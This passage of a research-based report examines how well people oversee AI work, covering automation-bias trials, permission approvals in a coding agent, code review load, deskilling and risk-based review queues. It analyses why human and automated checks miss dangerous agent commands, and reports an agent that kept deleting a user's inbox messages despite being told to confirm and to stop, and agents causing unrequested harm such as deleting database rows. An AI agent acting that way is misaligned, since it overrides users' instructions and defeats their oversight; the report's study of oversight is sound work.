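The trial also lacked a group that worked without AI advice. Its control group received correct advice in all six cases, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of useful help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), US physicians who worked on written cases with only conventional resources scored 75%. If the physicians in Pakistan would also have scored 75% without AI, missing help would account for about 10 of the 28 points lost on each case with wrong advice, and harm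 for about 18. The two trials had different physicians and their cases may have differed in difficulty, so this split is only an illustration.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) did include an unaided group. The researchers gave online volunteers difficult questions that GPT-5-mini, a small language model, had answered with low confidence. Some volunteers saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, and others saw only the question. Seeing the answers raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

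Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as overreliance, and found individual cases in which people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut on a tedious question. On average, though, people who saw wrong answers did no worse than people who saw none, so the simplest explanation of the difference is that only right answers help. But the unaided group was right so seldom that wrong advice could hardly lower accuracy further, and the second of the two answers was sometimes right when the first was wrong. Wrong advice could lower accuracy more among physicians who get most cases right on their own.

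A wrong payment costs the example firm the same whichever explanation is right, but the remedy differs. If reviewers defer to the machine, hiding the AI system's "matches contract" label until they have looked at the contract may help. If they are persuaded by plausible information whatever its source, they need better evidence to check it against, and they would be just as likely to approve a plausible mistake from a human clerk.

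### Forming one's own view first

Hiding the label for a while is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. In the usual version, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which cognitive forcing interfaces reduced overreliance, but the newer trials are less encouraging.

In the heart-sound study, one group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. According to Neely, this did not improve their performance. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong and an independent view should have helped most, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 48 physicians in the study, that gap may be chance, but it doesn't suggest that forming a view first protected them from the AI's errors.

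Everett and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 physicians. The 43 who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis scored 82%, and the 27 who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, a difference of 3.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored 87%, so physicians usually had little to gain by sticking to their own first answer. The trial shows that forming a view first can reduce the benefit of good advice, but it can't show whether doing so protects people from bad advice.

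It also revealed a flaw in the remedy. Physicians who went first gave their answers to the AI system, which was meant to analyse the case independently and then compare the two opinions. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in cases where the AI went first. The physician's answers had apparently influenced the AI's, so its agreement was worth much less as a second opinion. A firm that wants two independent opinions has to keep each reviewer from seeing the other's until both are complete.

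Reviewers can also form a view first and still overlook a wrong recommendation. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 instructional videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's ratings and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's ratings by at least two points. They told the raters that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. The raters disagreed 44% of the time with the 26 altered ratings that could be checked against the video, and they disagreed with 10% of the sound ones.

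The raters missed more than half of the errors, but the errors hardly affected their own ratings. Where the AI's rating was wrong, they changed only 21% of their ratings, and only 17% of those changes went towards the planted error, so the errors misled them in about 11 of 312 ratings. Recording their own ratings first may have protected them. But Dong and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's ratings first, and the raters may just have been reluctant to change anything, since they seldom changed their ratings when the AI was right either.

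A reviewer who works out every payment from scratch before seeing the AI system's draft has done the whole job by hand, so the firm saves nothing by delegating it. Asking the reviewer to find only the bank account and amount in the contract before seeing the draft would take less time, but none of these trials tested a check that narrow.

### Telling people which answers to doubt

A second trial by the group in Pakistan had a better result. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also got a nudge that showed them ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and rated each recommendation with a number and a red, amber or green light. The ratings were based on the average judgement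 of three language models from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The nudge trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which one worked. The coloured light reminds physicians to pay attention, but it also gives them new information about which answers are probably wrong. The physicians may have examined the doubtful cases more closely, or they may have deferred to three models instead of one. Researchers could test this by showing some physicians a green light on a wrong answer. If those physicians did worse than physicians who saw no light, they would have been trusting the light without checking more carefully.

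If the example firm used such a light, nearly all of its payments would be green, and its reviewers might soon stop reading them. They would then be less likely than before to catch a severe error that all three models missed.

### From one error in four to one in a thousand

In these trials, errors were common and sessions were short. The physicians in Pakistan who got partly wrong advice were shown three errors in 75 minutes, or one every 25 minutes. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each payment, when one in a thousand is faulty, would see a faulty payment about once in two months of full-time work.

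When raters in Dong and colleagues' study disagreed with either a sound rating or a planted error, it was a planted error about three times in five, so disagreeing was usually justified. If they checked 1,000 items containing one error and disagreed just as readily, they would raise about 100 false alarms and have less than an even chance of catching the error. They would probably start to demand more evidence before objecting, as people do when searching for rare targets, and so become even less likely to catch it.

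A similar trial with realistic error rates would have to be much larger. To measure a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points either way, researchers need reviewers to look at roughly 92 faulty items. If one item in a thousand is faulty, that takes about 92,000 reviews. The 181 recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment read 7,964 applications between them, which at that rate would have contained about eight errors.

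So the catch rates in these trials are probably too high for work in which errors are rare, but people doing real work could catch more errors for other reasons. A physician with a real patient can order another test, and a payments clerk can call the supplier. Both also have far more at stake than someone judging a fictitious case, and they may know the usual mistakes in their work better than a volunteer would.

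The trials also provide little evidence about severe errors. Dong and colleagues' raters noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. But a severe error, such as a payment to a sanctioned company, can look ordinary.

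## Records of daily use: approvals and code review

Unlike in those trials, hardly anyone in daily work knows which outputs are wrong, so a company's records show how often people approve AI work but seldom how many errors they miss. The most complete records come from programming, where tools log approvals and code changes.

### Approving 97% of requests

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

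If most requests are safe, even careful users will approve most of them. Suppose 2% are bad, meaning a careful user would refuse them. Someone who refuses exactly those requests approves 98%, which is more than the real users did. The table shows three people who each approve 970 requests out of 1,000.

| Type of user | Bad requests refused, out of 20 | Sound requests refused, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
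| Catches every bad request | 20 | 10 |
| Catches 60% of them | 12 | 18 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 0.6 | 29.4 |

The approval rate only puts a ceiling on the catch rate:

highest possible catch rate = share of requests refused / share of requests that are bad

If 2% of requests are bad, a user who refuses 3% could be catching all of them or almost none. If 10% were bad, the same user could catch at most 30% of the bad requests, and the approval rate would be good evidence of carelessness. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. It checks only the actions that simpler rules can't settle, so the share among all actions is probably lower.

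The rejected plans show that users don't approve everything Claude Code proposes, but rejecting a plan is a different kind of decision from refusing a command. Users can reject a sound plan just because they want something else, while refusing a bad command requires them to understand what it would do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions, and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

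An approval also doesn't always mean that the user is happy with that kind of action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners examined a request depended on its consequences, but also on how much they trusted the agent and how pressed for time they were. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since users may be approving out of fatigue.

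The 97% also leaves out every action Claude Code took without asking. Anthropic says 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. People therefore check a smaller share of its actions than one would infer from counting approvals.

### One dangerous command in a session

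Anthropic had to plant errors to measure the catch rate. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

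The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline in attention that laboratory studies find, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

People also added little to the automated check. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked, so they were weakest where a second check would have been most useful.

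Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers worked in a mock environment with none of their own code at risk, so they might have approved commands that they would refuse at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, so the 89% means little without the share of safe commands that auto mode blocks.

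People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved actions one by one stopped about 60% of those seven, and an automated reviewer stopped about 54%. The large advantage that Anthropic found for its own check may therefore not hold for other checks and tasks.

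The difference between 60% and 13.6% fits the prevalence effect, since 39% of the actions in Yan's experiment were bad, while Anthropic's testers encountered only one bad command in a whole session. But the tasks and the people also differed, and Yan's participants had first practised on eight examples.

Reducing the number of requests didn't help in Yan's experiment. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions and approved most of the rest themselves. The groups differed in more than the number of requests, so the rules may have given people a false sense of safety.

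Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm happens overall.

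### Experience and intervening by exception

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work Claude Code does between one user message and the next.)

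Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch, and step in when something goes wrong. Fewer interventions can also go with better work. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

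The same figures also fit complacency. Users who switch to automatic approval give up a check on every action, and the extra interruptions may not replace it. When Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, and a turn has about ten actions, so they interrupt about once every 110 actions. If a third of those interruptions are corrections, that is about one correction every 350 actions. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the 350 were wrong.

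Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have trusted the tool early on.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, partly supports each reading. It found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Developers also took some account of risk. Only 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services. But those who gave agents more freedom didn't compensate with more safeguards, and they tended to approve requests with less scrutiny. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what agents did.

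Developers who reviewed agents' code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it isn't only because the heaviest users hear of more problems. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse.

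Intervening by exception works only if the user notices in time and can still undo the damage. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Anthropic notes that software suits this style of supervision unusually well, because people can test and compare code before they release it. The example firm can't recall a payment after sending it, so its reviewers could supervise this way only if there were a delay between the AI system's decision and the transfer.

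### Twice as many changes and less human review

In software, people check finished code as well as approving an agent's commands. Developers usually submit the code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads before it joins the main codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, each active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

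Pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Review coverage and depth both fell.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. People reviewed more code in total than before. But for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310.

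He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. That time includes waiting, so reviewers did not necessarily spend 20% longer reading. The AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a queue of changes waiting for reviewers who can't keep up. The company shortened the queue by letting more changes skip human review.

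The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This is fair evidence that code quality didn't suddenly collapse, and it may mean that the human reviews the company gave up had been catching little, or that the automated reviews caught as much. But reversions are a weak measure of severe errors. Developers reverse a change only after somebody has noticed the fault, traced it to that change, and decided to undo it instead of writing a repair, so an undiscovered security hole leads to no reversion. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole, 2.6-fold against 1.8-fold, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

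A reversed change also counts the same whether it misplaced a button or caused a day-long outage. If severe errors are as rare as in the payments example, the share of reversed changes would barely rise even if severe errors became ten times as common. To detect such an increase, a company would have to weight incidents by the damage they cause.

This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target. Elsewhere, review coverage varies widely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with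 no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so it may have come from a few prolific people whose work got little review rather than from reviewers treating AI code differently.

### Whether reviewers lose skill

Reviewers who stay attentive could still get worse if they no longer practise the work they check. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight depends on, and that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire them. They draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

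The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible growths on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review that described the mammogram experiment, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when the doctors were using AI for other patients, the rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) to 22.4%. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal difference could explain some of the fall.

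A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. From the first phase to the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

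The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they examined these patients without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably lost a habit of looking carefully more than an ability to recognise adenomas. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a real loss. The results for its six experienced doctors are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also counted polyps by size, without the laboratory test that identifies an adenoma.

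Both studies measured how well doctors do a task alone, not how well they notice an AI system's mistakes. Reviewers of payments or code might lose less skill than the doctors did, because judging finished work is itself practice, or they might lose more, because they seldom do the original task. If the example firm's reviewers lost skill in the same proportion as the Polish doctors, their catch rate would fall from 60% to about 47%. With 5% of payments checked, the errors the firm missed would rise only from 48.5 to 48.8 a month. If it checked every payment, missed errors would rise from 20 to about 26 a month, and its expected losses would rise by about $138,000 a month.

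## Sorting work by risk: rules and measured results

The example firm could make its checks more effective by choosing which payments to review, but it needs a way to rank them.

### What makes an item worth checking

A check saves money only if the payment is wrong, the reviewer notices, and noticing prevents a loss. It also uses time that the reviewer could have spent on another payment. The value of a check is therefore

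value per minute = error probability × catch rate × avoidable cost / minutes of review

Reviewers should start with the highest-scoring items and work down until they run out of time or reach the break-even point, past which a minute of review saves less than it costs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI answers with a similar formula, but use a score for how easily an error can be repaired instead of the catch rate.

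Ranking by error probability alone gives a very different order. The figures in this table are invented.

| Type of payment | Error probability | Catch rate | Avoidable cost | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly scanned invoice under $200 | 5% | 60% | $100 | 20 | $0.15 |
| Invoice for goods that never arrived | 2% | 5% | $2,000 | 20 | $0.10 |
| Typical invoice | 0.5% | 60% | $2,000 | 20 | $0.30 |
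| Payment to a new bank account | 0.2% | 90% | $50,000 | 5 | $18.00 |

The formula puts the new bank accounts first, although they are the least likely to be wrong, because a five-minute call to the supplier usually shows whether the account is right. A firm that ranked by risk would check them last and start with the bad scans. The formula puts missing goods last because the invoice looks normal, so a reviewer who reads it will almost never notice the problem. If reviewer time costs $1 a minute, the new bank accounts are the only payments in the table worth checking.

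The same reasoning applies within a single item. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had AI models score all ten. They then predicted the paper's average review score from the AI scores plus human judgements on only three aspects. The prediction was almost as accurate as one that used human judgements on all ten.

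The three best aspects were those where the human judgement affected the result and the AI's scores left much of that judgement unexplained. An AI that always scores one point too high doesn't need a reviewer, because the firm can subtract a point. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, so their result is probably optimistic. But it suggests that a payments reviewer could check the bank account and the amount and skip most of the other fields.

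### Features for setting risk tiers

Nobody can estimate these quantities separately for 10,000 payments, so firms group work into risk tiers, each with its own coverage and review depth. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, suggests that a system for escalating cases to people might consider consequence, reversibility and novelty, among other things. Jarmak offers this as design advice, without measurements of how well it works. Each useful feature changes one or more terms of the formula.

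| Feature | Effect on the value of a check |
|---|---|
| Severity | A costlier error raises the avoidable cost |
| Reversibility | If the firm can undo the error cheaply, the avoidable cost is small |
| Chance of later discovery | If someone else will find the error in time, the avoidable cost is small |
| Novelty | Unfamiliar work has a higher, or at least less certain, error probability |
| Ease of checking | A quick and reliable check has a higher catch rate and takes fewer minutes |

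It's easy to forget that a check saves less when the error would be found and corrected later anyway. If the firm pays a $2,000 invoice twice, and the supplier's monthly statement reveals the duplicate 80% of the time and leads to a refund, a check before payment saves only $400 on average. A payment to a fraudster's account may also be discovered within the month, but by then the money is gone, so later discovery doesn't reduce the avoidable cost.

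Novelty is different because the firm's own records contain little information about new work. The firm can put work involving a new form, country or model version in a high tier until it has a sample of that work, then move the work down.

Jarmak advises against combining all the features into one unexplained risk score, because reviewers need to see why an item reached them. Measures chosen because they are easy to collect, such as the size of a code change, can also misrepresent risk.

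### The example firm with a sorted queue

Suppose the firm can usually recover a wrong payment from its regular suppliers, who credit it against the next invoice. But 500 of the month's 10,000 payments go to recipients who would never return the money, and the one severe error must be among these 500. The 49 ordinary errors are spread evenly over all the payments.

| Payments checked, at $20 each | Chance of catching the severe error | Cost of checks plus expected loss |
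|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 3% | $1,075,060 |
| The 500 irreversible ones | 60% | $505,060 |
| All 10,000 | 60% | $639,200 |

Sorting makes the same 500 checks twenty times as likely to catch the severe error. It is also better than checking every payment, because the other 9,500 checks would cost $190,000 and prevent only about $56,000 of ordinary losses. The firm should check every payment only if it can't tell which ones could contain a severe error.

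It should also check the irreversible payments much more closely. If the catch rate follows Lijo's curve, the best amount to spend on checking each of the 500 is about $99, which would catch 99% of errors and bring the total down to about $153,000. That would take about five full-time reviewers. The curve probably doesn't hold at that level of spending, since someone who has missed an error for an hour may never see it. But the money could be better spent on a second reviewer or a call to the recipient than on more reading.

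### When the tiers are wrong

If the firm's sorting puts the severe error in the top tier 90% of the time, the chance of catching it falls from 60% to 54%. If it does so only half the time, the chance is 30%. Even crude sorting is well worth doing, because the top tier holds 5% of the payments and checking it beats random checks as long as it contains the severe error more than 5% of the time.

Sorting work by risk can catch fewer errors than random checks when the same mistake causes an error and makes the work look low-risk. If the AI system confuses a new recipient with a regular supplier of a similar name, it pays the wrong company and files the payment as low-risk. The firm can guard against this by sorting on records that the AI system didn't write, such as the bank's list of past recipients. People can also get around the sorting rules. If staff know that reviewers check everything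 above $50,000, some may split larger invoices in two to avoid review.

The lowest-risk tier still needs a random sample. Without one, the firm can't estimate the error rate of most of its work or tell whether its sorting has failed. In *Pinocchio* (2026), which tested a way to estimate a language model's uncertainty, 27 of the 571 answers in the tier marked reliable (4.7%) were wrong.

Random checks of the lowest tier are unlikely to catch a severe error there, but they are a good way to detect bad sorting. Suppose the firm recognises only 450 of the 500 irreversible payments and leaves the other 50 among 9,550 that it considers safe. If reviewers check 300 of those 9,550 at random, they have less than a 2% chance of catching a severe error hidden in that tier. If they also check how the firm sorted each payment, they have an 80% chance of seeing at least one that belongs in the top tier.

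Jarmak recommends sampling flagged cases to estimate false alarms and unflagged cases to estimate misses. The second sample should include extra cases of the kinds where the sorting probably fails, so the firm then has to weight the results to match the normal mix of work.

### A test of ranking by value

Park and colleagues tested their formula on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had altered to make them wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, nearly all of those selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk or by value, so about 60% of the wrong answers went unreviewed either way. But about 102 of the errors selected by value could be corrected with the available evidence, compared with only about 43 of those selected by risk. As a result, ranking by value left 72% of the wrong answers uncorrected, while ranking by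 risk left 88%.

However, the value ranking did worse on severe errors. When Park and colleagues weighted each error by severity, the share that went unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%. Their formula gave a wrong number a severity of 1 and a repair score of 1.0, and a wrong conclusion a severity of 3 and a repair score of 0.2. Multiplied together, these gave the wrong number 1.0 and the wrong conclusion 0.6, so the wrong number ranked higher. Answers that overstated the scope of a finding scored even lower. In the run that the researchers broke down by error type, none of the 60 such answers reached a reviewer.

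This ordering makes sense if spotting an error helps only when the reviewer can correct it immediately. But a payments reviewer can avoid most of the loss by stopping a suspicious payment, even without knowing the right amount, so the catch rate is a better term than repairability for the example firm.

The advantage also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how good the firm's guesses for the formula are, and a firm would have to check both. When only 5% of answers were wrong, the gap narrowed to 63% against 55%. When Park and colleagues raised both parts of the repair score by 0.2, the value ranking did slightly worse than ranking by risk.

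### Using the AI system's own confidence

Error probability is the hardest term to estimate. The easiest estimate to get is the AI system's own confidence rating for each item, which lets reviewers start with the lowest-rated items. Ahuja measured how much review this saves in the tests on finance documents, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of the items. Ahuja chose a confidence cut-off using half of the cases and applied it to the other half, as a firm would have to apply it to new work.

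| Set-up | Share needing review | Share needing review with hindsight | Combinations of model and task within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 100% | 38% | 20 of 20 |
| Answer with sources and stated confidence | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, plus a second pass to check itself | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 |

A plain tool gives reviewers nothing to sort by, so they have to check everything. Asking the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence halved the review work, though too many errors got through in three of the 20 combinations. Adding the second pass saved a little more review, but the whole set-up took 2.3 times as long as a plain answer and exceeded the error limit once more.

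The hindsight column shows how much work would seem to need review if an evaluator picked the cut-off after seeing which items were wrong. For the plain tool, the estimate is 38%, far below the real figure of 100%. For the tool that states its confidence, the estimate is 40%, much closer to the real figure of 49%. A buyer should ask vendors whether they set the cut-off before or after seeing the answers.

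A limit on the number of errors also does little for the example firm. Its 0.5% error rate meets a 1% limit without any checks, yet it loses more than $1 million a month. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. The tool that stated its confidence got 5.2% of items wrong on average, and reviewers who catch 60% of errors would leave 2.1% of items wrong even if they checked everything.

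### Calibration and ranking

An AI system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 90% of the payments to which it gives 90% confidence should be correct. If the system is calibrated, the firm can subtract the stated confidence from 100% and use the result as the error probability in the formula.

But a calibrated figure can still be useless for sorting. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that always states its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated. If the example firm's AI system reported 99.5% confidence in every payment, its confidence would match its accuracy, but reviewers still couldn't tell the 50 faulty payments from the others. For sorting, the system has to report lower confidence when it is wrong. In Ahuja's tests, tools that stated their confidence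 ranked a right item above a wrong one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For summaries of real filings, the figure was 52%.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence by its average squared distance from the truth (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model didn't have the best score. Five models scored worse than one that guesses at random among the four options and always states 25%.

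Models with the same stated confidence can also differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested several recent models on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it got 97.1% of the answers right. Gemini-3.1-Pro's average confidence was almost the same, at 97.8%, but it got 84.3% right. A firm therefore has to compare stated confidence with checked results on its own tasks, and repeat the comparison whenever the vendor changes the model.

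Confident mistakes are the worst case for this kind of sorting because reviewers get to them last. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) looked at these errors in financial question answering, with enough reviewer time to check 20% of the answers. Methods that sorted by signals in the model's output caught 7–25% of the confident errors, compared with the 20% that random selection would have caught. Methods that read the model's internal activity caught 26–40%, but a firm that rents a model from a vendor usually can't access that activity.

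Disagreement between two AI systems is another signal. *EviSearch* (2026) used two agents to extract data from reports of clinical trials, and sent reviewers a queue based on where the agents disagreed. The queue held 15.6% of the table's cells and 40% of its errors, leaving 60% of the errors outside it. Reviewing the queue raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing a random selection of the same size raised it to 93.0%.

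Every such result is worth comparing with random selection, because a system can catch more errors just by sending more work to people. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) combined a model's verdicts with other signals of uncertainty. For one of its two models, this raised the share of errors sent to review from 68% to 87%, but it also raised the share of all cases sent to review from 49% to 79%. A random 79% of cases would have contained about 79% of the errors.

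### AI review as a first filter

A second AI system can read every item at little cost and pass the suspicious ones to people. The first judge described earlier would flag about 140 of the example firm's payments, 40 of them correctly. Reviewers who check those 140 and catch 60% of the errors find 24 for $2,800. With 500 random checks, they find 1.5 for $10,000. Errors are also much more common among flagged payments, at 29%, which should help reviewers stay attentive.

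False alarms limit how far a firm can sort work by risk. Jarmak notes that a false alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 needless flags in a million sound actions. If there are only a few dozen real errors, reviewers may soon learn to dismiss every flag.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated combining AI flags with risk scores in the main US food-assistance programme. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their over- and underpayments total at least 6% of the money they issue. A statistical risk score shows which cases are likely to contain an error, but not where to look. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, but the AI can't flag income that the applicant never mentioned.

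Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, risk scores alone brought 25 below that level, AI flags alone brought 19, and the two together brought 26. In the 25 jurisdictions where risk scores succeeded both alone and combined with AI flags, using them alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

Much of that ratio comes from Chohlas-Wood's assumptions. In the simulation, 80% of flags are right and reviewers fix 80% of the real errors they check, so a five-minute flag check corrects 0.64 errors on average. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and corrects an existing error half the time. If one part in five had an error, an ordinary check would correct 0.1 errors on average. Nobody has measured how well an AI system flags errors in real case files. The combination remained cheaper in most places under every alternative Chohlas-Wood tried, but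 the number of jurisdictions that AI flags alone could bring below 6% ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the AI could detect.

Tests with planted errors measure how many mistakes AI reviewers catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something the paper should contain, such as a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An AI that reviews payments might similarly overlook a missing credit note unless the firm gives it a list of what each file must contain.

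The best system in Litvak made 512 comments on the ten papers, and someone would have to read them all. Litvak didn't check how many of the comments that matched no planted error were justified, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

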